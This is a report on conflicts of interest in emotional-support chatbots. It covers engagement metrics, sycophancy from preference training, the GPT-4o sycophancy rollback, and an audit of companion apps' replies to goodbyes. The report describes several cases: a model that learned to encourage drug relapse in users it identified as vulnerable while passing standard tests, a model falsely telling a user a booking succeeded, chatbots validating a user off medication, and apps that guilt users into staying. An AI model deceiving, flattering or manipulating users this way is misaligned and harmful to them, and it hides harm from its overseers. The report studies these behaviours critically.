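# Conflicts of interest when wellness companies define safe behaviour for emotional AI

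## Who sells emotional AI, and where does the conflict of interest lie?

Emotional AI is any chatbot that people use for emotional support or companionship, whatever its maker built it for. The term covers Replika, which sells an ongoing friendship or romance with an AI character, and ChatGPT when someone uses it to talk about a divorce. The idea dates back at least to ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist using keyword matching and scripted lines (Congressional Research Service, *AI Chatbots as Companions*, 2026). Current chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. They can respond to almost anything a user writes without scripted replies.

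Without standard outside testing, the companies that sell the chatbots make many of the safety decisions themselves. These include what a good reply to a lonely or suicidal person looks like, how to test for it, and when a product is safe enough to release. The companies' income depends partly on what they decide.

### How many people use chatbots this way

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults. About half of them use chatbots, and one in ten use them for emotional support (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Among adults under 30, the share who use them for emotional support is one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Companionship is a less common use, at 4% of adults according to The Next Web (2026).

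The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, stated in its November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. That matches a November 2025 survey by the research institute RAND, which put the share at 19%, up from about 13% early that year, according to AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots*. In the earlier round, use was most common at ages 18 to 21, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025).

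Other surveys give higher numbers for adults, and most of the gap probably comes from the wording. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that 22% of adults use chatbots for mental health advice, a broader category than emotional support. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) gives a figure of 27% of adult internet users, but it counts anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two-thirds of the people counted had used one for entertainment, and only 20% of them had turned to one when lonely. That 20% is about 5% of all adult internet users, close to Pew's figure for companionship.

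In the Elon survey, 83% of the people counted had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. These figures count people, not hours, so they may understate companion apps' share of intense use. Still, an account of commercial pressure that covers only Replika and its rivals would miss most users.

The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) cites loneliness, a shortage of therapists and insurance that many therapists do not accept as reasons people turn to software. Chatbots are also cheap and available at any hour.

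### Four kinds of product, and who pays for each

The boundaries between types of product are unsettled. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI held a workshop on the question in June 2026 with clinicians, developers and policymakers. Its summary, *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026), reports no broad consensus on what counts as an AI mental health tool. Sorting the products by purpose and by payer gives four workable groups.

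Companion apps sell friendship, romance or role-play with an AI character. Character.AI is one of the largest. Analysts at Sacra estimate that in July 2025 it was earning at a rate of $30 million a year, mainly from a $9.99 monthly subscription that buys faster replies and voice calls, and partly from advertising. The company has reported about 20 million monthly users. Even if all its revenue came from subscribers paying the full monthly price, it would have only about 250,000 subscribers, a little over 1% of users. Nearly everyone on the platform talks for free, and the company earns from them only if they later subscribe or see an advertisement. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) describes much the same model across the sector, in which the basic product is free, extras are paid, and most revenue comes from subscriptions. Some companies also sell in-app purchases. MiniMax,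 the Chinese firm behind the companion app Talkie, lists "token-based in-app purchases" in its Hong Kong stock exchange filing, alongside subscriptions and online marketing.

Wellness apps offer help with mood, stress or personal growth without making medical claims, so they generally fall outside medical-device regulation. One example, Wysa, has a free version and a paid subscription and also sells to employers and health services, so the same chatbot can bring in revenue from both individual subscribers and organisations.

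Some mental-health platforms, such as Spring Health, sell employers access to therapists, coaches and software as a staff benefit. Employees usually pay little or nothing. Employers commonly pay a fixed fee for each covered employee, though some vendors charge by the session and some tie part of the fee to results.

General assistants such as ChatGPT make money from monthly subscriptions, business licences and usage fees for software developers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would also test advertisements on its Free and Go plans and keep its more expensive plans ad-free, according to Thrad (2026), an advertising vendor. Muldoon and Parke exclude general assistants from their analysis of companion apps because the financial incentives differ so much. That was a reasonable choice in 2025, though advertising would narrow the difference.

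### When does a longer conversation pay?

Engagement is how much people use a product. Companies measure it by session length, messages sent, or days active in a month. These measures don't show whether the use did any good. Someone who writes a short mood diary every night and someone who cannot stop talking to a fictional boyfriend may both be counted as active for 30 days. Some developers have nonetheless treated engagement as the goal. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot whose makers explicitly optimised it for engagement.

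Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time. If 1,000 people install an app on 1 March and 250 of them open it on 31 March, thirty-day retention is 25%. For a subscription business, retention matters more than session length, because a customer who stays ten months pays twice as much as one who stays five, even if both talk for only a few minutes a day. Retention is an awkward measure for anything resembling care, because a user who feels better and no longer needs the app lowers it as much as one who found the app useless.

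The four groups of products use the same few revenue models, and an extra hour of conversation is worth more to the company under some of these models than others.

| How the company gets paid | Example | Does an extra hour of talk bring in more? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Character.AI, Wysa | Not that month, though it may make renewal more likely |
| In-app purchases | Talkie | Often: more time gives more occasions to buy |
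| Advertising | ChatGPT's Free and Go plans | Usually: more time gives more space to sell |
| Employer contract, fixed fee | Mental-health platforms | No |
| Employer contract, fee per session | Mental-health platforms | Only if it leads to more billable sessions |

The conflict of interest is harder to locate when users pay a flat subscription. The company pays for the computing power behind every message, so a subscriber who talks all night is less profitable that month than one who rarely uses the app. The company needs subscribers to be attached enough to renew, and long conversations may or may not create that attachment. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and that advertising like that on social media could multiply this by five. The three cents is an average, so it does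 not mean that one more hour from the same subscriber brings in three cents more.

Employer contracts change the conflict of interest but don't remove it. Under a fixed fee, long conversations add costs without adding revenue, so the vendor has little reason to make its chatbot clingy. But the vendor needs the employer to renew, and the employer will often decide using the vendor's own figures on how many staff signed up, how many improved and how much the company saved on medical claims. This can tempt the vendor to measure and report outcomes too favourably, or to move people from therapists to cheaper software sooner than is good for them.

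### Sycophancy and preference training

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Suppose a man writes that his sister forgot his birthday, that this proves she never cared about him, and that he is about to tell her never to call again. A warm reply might be, "That sounds like it really hurt. One missed birthday can mean a lot of things, though. Is this new, or has she been distant for a while?" A sycophantic reply might be, "She's shown you who she is. You deserve better, and cutting her off takes real strength." The second reply is easy to confuse with kindness because it is as gentle as the first, but it endorses his judgment of his sister on the evidence of one angry message and encourages a step he may regret.

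In the Elon University survey, 35% of users said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much. The harm from this probably varies a good deal from person to person. The Stanford HAI summary singles out obsessive-compulsive disorder. Asking for reassurance is often part of the illness, and a chatbot that always provides it can feed the compulsion. The workshop could not establish how often that happens, or to whom, because the companies hold most of the conversation data.

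Preference training, one likely source of the behaviour, means training a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their choices, rate higher. In the common version, raters see two replies to the same message and pick one. Developers then train a second model to predict those picks by giving every reply a score, and they adjust the chatbot until its replies score well. Under the usual formula, the probability that reply A beats reply B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's, so a one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance of being picked. The formula has no term for whether a reply is true or how the rater feels a week later. If raters even slightly prefer being told they are right, the scores will favour replies that do so. The scores therefore depend heavily on whether the company uses clinicians, paid contractors or users pressing a thumbs-up button as raters, and on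 what instructions it gives them.

GAO points out that no universal off switch exists for sycophancy. Users can change their own settings and prompts, and companies can change the standing instructions a model receives and the reward signals in its training. The great majority of people never change a setting, so only the company's choices affect them.

### What makes this a conflict of interest

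Medicine has developed the idea of a conflict of interest more fully than most fields. The usual definition comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who in 1993 described conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as financial gain (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). In 2009 an Institute of Medicine committee adapted Thompson's definition. Its version, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, covers any situation that raises the risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a judgement meant to serve a primary one. The committee stated that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest actually influences anyone.

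The committee called secondary interests legitimate and even desirable within limits. It focused on money mainly because money is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship. It also answered the objection that people should be judged by their decisions. Outsiders can rarely infer motives, especially an institution's, and the people competent to judge a decision may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Both replies apply fairly well to chatbots. A psychiatrist outside the company can see the model it sells, but not the versions it rejected or its reasons for rejecting them.

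A company that sells emotional AI has a conflict of interest more in judging its product's safety than in selling it. The committee wrote its definition for doctors and researchers, who accept a duty to put patients or truth first. One could fairly object that a company selling role-play has accepted no such duty, and that wanting to sell a product is no more a conflict of interest for it than for a shoe shop. But when a company tells the public that its chatbot is safe for people in distress, or writes the test meant to show this, users rely on its judgement much as patients rely on a doctor's, because they have no practical way to check it. The parallel is closer for a wellness app that advertises its clinical advisers than for an app that openly sells fiction.

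Some hard choices fall outside the definition. A company deciding whether its chatbot should alert someone when an adult confides suicidal thoughts has to weigh privacy against safety. The committee would call this a conflict of obligation because both are primary interests. Deciding whether to interrupt a paying user's fifth hour of conversation is different because revenue is also at stake.

None of this establishes that revenue has biased anyone's judgement. The Stanford HAI summary describes business models that maximise engagement as "structurally at odds" with healthy use, and Muldoon and Parke argue that developers can profit from prolonging the loneliness they promise to relieve. Both arguments are based on incentives, and Muldoon and Parke also grant that commercial and user interests align up to a point, since people pay for things they value. Knox and colleagues list commercial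 incentives among the possible causes of harm but call the causal links hypotheses for later testing.

### How a company's choice becomes a norm

A company can make its own view of safe behaviour the working standard in several ways. The most direct is through product defaults, such as how agreeable the chatbot is, whether it remembers past confessions and whether it suggests a break. Companies also write policies that tell staff and contractors what to allow, and outsiders may not learn of them for years. Knox and colleagues cite press reports that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots explicitly permitted "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. Those rules defined acceptable behaviour for the people training and checking the chatbots until journalists obtained them.

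A company can spread its view of safety beyond its own product by creating a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test conversations with scoring rules. Spring Health led the creation of VERA-MH, a benchmark for how chatbots handle suicide risk. According to the Stanford HAI summary, most existing metrics, such as the percentage of messages that show possible signs of an emergency, reflect developers' technical priorities, and fewer reflect the aims of mental health care. Whoever funds a study can also influence which outcome it measures and how long the follow-up lasts. The Congressional Research Service says that much of what is known about these chatbot interactions comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. Companies also set up advisory councils of clinicians, and they choose both the members and the questions put to them.

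Lobbying is the remaining channel, and companies can gain a great deal from small changes to a bill's wording. The Congressional Research Service quotes one proposal in Congress, the CHAT Act, that would count software as a companion chatbot only if its "primary purpose" is to imitate friendship, companionship, emotional exchange or therapy. That definition would plainly cover Replika but arguably not ChatGPT, which far more people use for emotional support. ChatGPT's maker therefore has a financial interest in whether the word "primary" stays in the bill.

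## How do engagement measures shape what a chatbot says?

A chatbot's default manner, including how readily it agrees with people, comes largely from training. Companies can use records of how users reacted to earlier versions to guide that training and to choose which new version to release. If flattering replies get more thumbs-ups or return visits, training and selecting for those reactions will tend to favour flattery, even if nobody asks for it.

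### From a user's reaction to the next version

The company first logs how users respond to the chatbot. Meta, for example, lets people create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the signals Meta has tried using from those chats include whether a user writes back within ten minutes, reacts with a heart or a thumbs-up, gives a thumbs-down, or leaves a written comment.

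Developers can then use these signals in preference training, with a scoring model (called a reward model) that predicts whether a reply will get the desired reaction from users, instead of which reply raters would pick. Or they can leave the chatbot unchanged, have it draft several replies to each message, and send only the one the reward model scores highest. After training, a company can also use reactions by running an A/B test, in which it gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. It then releases the version that does best to everyone, and their use of it produces the next batch of logs.

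User reactions are usually one of several signals used to train a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. OpenAI chooses how much each signal counts, and that choice shapes the finished model.

### How little weight it takes

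An invented example shows how a modest weight can change the outcome. A company is choosing between two versions of a wellness chatbot. Version A scores 0.80 on quality and 0.60 on user approval. Version B is more flattering and scores 0.78 on quality and 0.70 on approval. The company gives approval a weight of w and quality the remaining 1 − w, so the totals are:

- A: 0.80(1 − w) + 0.60w = 0.80 − 0.20w
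- B: 0.78(1 − w) + 0.70w = 0.78 − 0.08w

B scores higher than A when 0.12w is greater than 0.02, so the weight on approval, w, must be more than one sixth. At a weight of 10%, A scores 0.780 and B scores 0.772. At 30%, A scores 0.740 and B scores 0.756. A manager who chose 30% could truthfully say that quality counted more than twice as much as approval.

The example assumes that the quality score reflects the harm done by flattery. If the company doesn't test for sycophancy, B may well score 0.80 on quality, the same as A, and any weight on approval above zero would then be enough to select B.

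Training gradually shifts the probability of each possible reply. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this shift increases agreement with false beliefs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common form of preference training. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward score and β is how strongly training favours higher scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(βr) than the correcting ones.

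Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief in 20% of its replies, and the reward model gives every agreeing reply one point more than every correcting reply. Training raises the share of agreeing replies to about 40% with β at 1, and to about 65% with β at 2. Drafting several replies and sending the one the reward model scores highest has a similar effect without changing the chatbot. With four drafts, the user gets an agreeing reply whenever at least one draft agrees, which happens 59% of the time.

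The same mathematics gives some grounds for optimism. If a chatbot almost never agrees with the belief before training, training has almost nothing to amplify, and if corrections score higher than agreement, training makes agreement rarer. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it while changing the model as little as possible. But in their experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher, and the language models' behaviour shifted towards it.

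### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented real case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update in April 2025, withdrew it within days, and published an account of what happened on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation syndicated in Khaleej Times, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

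Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, and that this was controversial internally. By the time of the update two years later, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure. A spokesperson said OpenAI looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is reasonable, but people may also come back because ChatGPT praises them.

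Engineers built many candidates for ChatGPT's April update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety tests. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. Then Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought its replies did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

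OpenAI's account matches the employees' on the main points, though it mentions only "usage patterns" and not users returning daily. The standard tests looked good, the A/B tests suggested that people liked the model, and some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI relied on the good results and released the model despite the testers' misgivings, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

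The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started right away. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites more worrying reports from users, including one who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking "your truth so clearly and powerfully". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

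In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account, it said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The employees who spoke to the Times similarly said that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI has not published the reward weights, so outsiders can't check how large the change was.

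Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback returned users to a version from late March, called GG, that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI chose GG because going back further would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. In its own account, OpenAI described the restored model only as having "more balanced responses", which was probably true compared with HH.

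OpenAI used user approval as a reward in training this update and then as a reason to release it. Return visits seem to have mattered only in the release decision. Neither account says that OpenAI trained HH to bring people back. The case is therefore fairly strong evidence that rewarding approval can produce flattery, and weaker evidence that pursuing engagement does. It does show that good engagement figures helped persuade OpenAI to release a flattering model despite an objection from the people best placed to notice the problem. The quick reversal also shows that flattery can harm a company, at least when it is crude enough to be mocked.

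### What happens when companies train for engagement

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published a much more direct attempt two years earlier. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argued that engagement and entertainment are the critical qualities to optimise in a social chatbot. They trained reward models on up to 24 million logged replies, each labelled with whether the user kept talking or asked for a different answer. For every message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

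Conversations became up to 70% longer. In a separate thirty-day test with new users, the Chai researchers compared a chatbot using each of three reward models with the same chatbot using none.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

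The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention. This suggests that aiming for long sessions is not even the best commercial strategy for a subscription business. The abstract presents the 70% gain in conversation length as leading to the 30% gain in retention, but the figures come from different experiments, and the table gives little support for such a simple link.

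Irvine and colleagues measured only engagement, so their results don't show whether the chatbot became more flattering, funnier or just more coherent. Factors unrelated to content also affected their measure. Adding a one-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by about 3%.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting, a simulated user described a temptation, such as returning to drug use, and approved of replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage the user within a few rounds of training. In another, the model hit an error while trying to book a ticket and learned to tell the user that the booking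 had gone through.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting responsive to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from details in their background and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A company that relies on such tests can therefore miss serious harm to a few users, because an average over ordinary users can hide it.

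The remedies tested were only partly effective. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when it made up three quarters of the training material. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but it sometimes made the behaviour subtler. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about the error and started steering users away from making the booking.

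The main limitation is that no real person took part. The researchers built the simulated users to reward harmful replies in four settings, one of which they concede was unrealistic. The study is good evidence that this kind of training can produce chatbots that find and exploit such users if they exist, but it can't show how many real users rate chatbots this way.

Meta has since published two studies with real users. The first is *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, by Han, Chen and colleagues (2025). They trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness and safety, but with a weight on hearts of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.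 This is close to the invented example above, except that the weights don't add up to one.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The tone became more positive, with more exclamation marks. The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Safety scores fell somewhat. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. It was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

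The "bye" column shows that training on an engagement measure does not always make a chatbot clingy. What a model learns depends on exactly when people press the button. People often give a heart at the end of a friendly exchange, so Meta's model learned to keep saying goodbye, even though hearts correlated with retention. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

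The CharacterFlywheel project pursued engagement over a longer period and more carefully. Nie and colleagues describe fifteen successive versions of Meta's character chatbot, developed with the stated goal of increasing how often and how much people used it. Trained annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and these rankings supplied the main reward. Meta also used predictions of whether a user would reply or give a thumbs-up to help select training examples. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta compared each new version with the existing one in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight versions increased engagement, raising how often people used the chatbot by up to 8.8% and how much they used it by up to 19.4%.

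The reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of cases on user conversations, yet people used the twelfth version 2.9% less. The team concluded that it had optimised too hard for an imperfect score, and it now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. This safeguard protects Meta from mistaking a high score for real engagement, but it doesn't protect users from real engagement that is bad for them.

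Over the fifteen versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Many users would welcome both changes, but a chatbot that lectures less may also challenge people less when they need it. Nie and colleagues give no figures that would show whether this happened. Meta screened conversations for safety violations and had testers attack each version before release. The main response measures the team lists include emoji use, response length and false refusals, but not sycophancy.

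### Warmth without any engagement data

A company may make a chatbot more sycophantic just by making it friendlier, without using engagement data. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, with instructions to make the style warmer but keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions that have checkable answers.

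Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by an average of 7.43 percentage points, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general trivia. The sycophancy test added a mistaken belief to each question, such as suggesting London when asking for the capital of France. On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In a separate comparison without mistaken beliefs, the gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The gap was 12.1 points when a question combined a mistaken belief with an expression of emotion. The abstract gives the overall rise in errors as 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages, but the averages are safer to rely on.

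Further training of any kind can damage a model, so as a control the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models kept nearly all their ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics and refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a company that ran only those standard tests would have seen little wrong.

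The experiment used factual questions, where a wrong answer is easy to identify, but most emotional conversations have no set of correct answers. The training was also simpler than that used by large companies, and the models are now old. Ibrahim and colleagues think the training resembles what many smaller companion and counselling apps do when they customise an existing model, which seems plausible. A wellness company could, with good intentions, make its chatbot warmer because its users want a kind one, and never look at a retention figure. It would still have a commercial reason to want a warm product, and it might have no test that would reveal the resulting errors.

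Counting wrong answers also avoids a problem in other research on sycophancy, which sometimes counts good manners as sycophancy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model rewrote people's comments on personal conflicts to sound more open to the other person's view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, including verdicts that the person was in the wrong, but the rewritten comments scored much higher on common measures of social sycophancy. A company could fairly object if critics used those measures to condemn a warm chatbot.

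### Design, side effect or imitation?

The man in the earlier example, whose chatbot told him that cutting off his sister took "real strength", can't know why it said so, because three different causes could produce the same reply. The company may have wanted an agreeable chatbot and told it to be one. The training may have rewarded agreement even if the company was aiming at something else. Or the model may have learned this from human writing, in which friends often comfort each other by taking sides.

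*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many ChatGPT users saw sycophancy as a business decision to keep them engaged, while some thought users themselves had taught the model to agree. These beliefs matter for trust, but they are poor evidence of what causes sycophancy, because users see only the replies.

Most of the evidence suggests that GPT-4o's flattery was a side effect. OpenAI's published rules already prohibited sycophancy, and the company would have had less reason to withdraw the flattery so quickly if it had wanted it. In remarks collected by Georgetown Law, staff also described a mistake, but gave somewhat different explanations. Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, pointed to unintended effects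 of a system message, the standing instructions given to the model. Both had an interest in calling it an accident. Internal documents could settle the question, and Georgetown Law lists what the company knew before 25 April as one of the points still unresolved.

The side-effect explanation usually assumes that people reward agreement when they compare replies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this in three large collections of human choices and found a weaker pattern than many people expected. In Anthropic's collection, paid workers preferred the more validating reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries. Much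 of the preference for validation appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

Some large differences don't show in the averages. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more validating reply, by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less validating one. Such claims are common in emotional conversations, so a company's choice of raters matters a great deal. Weak preferences in the data are only partly reassuring, because Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that hard training can turn a small gap in the rewards into a large change in behaviour.

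Companies increasingly use another model to do the rating, and the instructions for that model can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views". A small model trained on rules that emphasised each of twenty such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite value. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to encourage such agreement. When they chose twenty values at random, emphasising a value sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

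Memory had a larger effect and required no further training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so the effect is not inevitable. The profiles described invented people, and the test doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues work at Meta, which has an interest in where the blame for sycophancy falls, but the memory result hardly helps a company that builds personalised chatbots.

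Imitation is the hardest of the three explanations to test from outside a company. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language and reluctance to contradict people go together in human writing, so training a model towards one also trains it towards the other. They also say raters may have taught the models to put harmony before honesty. Their experiment can't separate these two explanations because all five models had already had the usual training to make them helpful assistants. A company could compare versions of its own model saved before and after preference training, or retrain it without user ratings and see what changes. For most commercial chatbots, only the company has the versions needed for these tests.

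The remedy depends on the cause. Changing an instruction may be enough if the behaviour was deliberate, while a training side effect calls for different rewards or different raters, and imitation may call for examples of people disagreeing kindly. The cause matters less for responsibility once a company knows about the problem. The flattery in the March version of GPT-4o may well have begun as an accident, but OpenAI decided to keep it when it made that version the default again, after its chief executive had publicly called the recent updates too sycophantic.

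## Do companion apps try to keep people from leaving?

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which is a clear sign that they want to stop. An app that responds by making them feel guilty is using a dark pattern, a design that steers users against their own intentions for the company's benefit.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School led a study of what companion apps do when users say goodbye, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The researchers first measured how common goodbyes are by searching chat logs for 60 expressions such as "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 11.5% of conversations with the wellness app Flourish, 11.8% of those from an earlier experiment, and 23.2% of those with Cleverbot, a chatbot that dates from 2008. Among the longest conversations the share sometimes passed 50%,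 which may be partly because longer conversations contain more words that could match. A company that wanted to spot departing users would still have an easy signal in at least one conversation in ten.

### The audit of six apps

The researchers then tested six widely used apps. GPT-4o played the user, making small talk for four exchanges. It then sent a ready-made goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times on each app, with a new account or a fresh conversation every time. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they almost always agreed.

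| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The shares below add up to more than 100%, evidently because some replies involved more than one tactic.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
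|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts it ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer ("Why? Are you going somewhere?") | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Dangles something the user will miss, such as a selfie | 16% |
| Restraint | Acts as if the user may not go, for example by grabbing an arm | 13% |
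| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The largest category is also the most debatable, because a friend might well say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. If we exclude every reply that used this tactic, at least 246 of the 1,000 goodbyes on the five companion apps (about a quarter) still drew a manipulative reply. Phrases such as "I exist solely for you" are harder to defend as ordinary politeness.

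Different versions of the paper give different overall figures. The abstract originally said 43%, but the results section gives 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies) for the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish, it would be 31%. The October 2025 revision corrected the abstract to 37% but still says "nearly half" in its closing discussion. The abstract for a later talk, in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), says "over one-third", which is the safest to quote. The revised abstract also calls the goodbyes "real farewells", but the researchers supplied them, and a language model wrote the user's side of the small talk. The apps' replies were real.

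The audit's conversations lasted only four exchanges, so they show how these apps treat a new user. Someone who has talked to the same character for a year may be treated better or worse. The average also weights each app equally, regardless of how many users it has.

De Freitas and colleagues had expected Flourish to behave differently and included it for contrast. It is a public benefit corporation, sold no premium extras at the time, and presents itself as a wellness companion. Flourish's result of zero shows that a chatbot can be friendly without pressing users to stay. It is weaker evidence that the business model explains the result, since Flourish also differs from the other apps in its purpose and characters, and De Freitas holds shares in it.

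### Did the tactics keep people talking?

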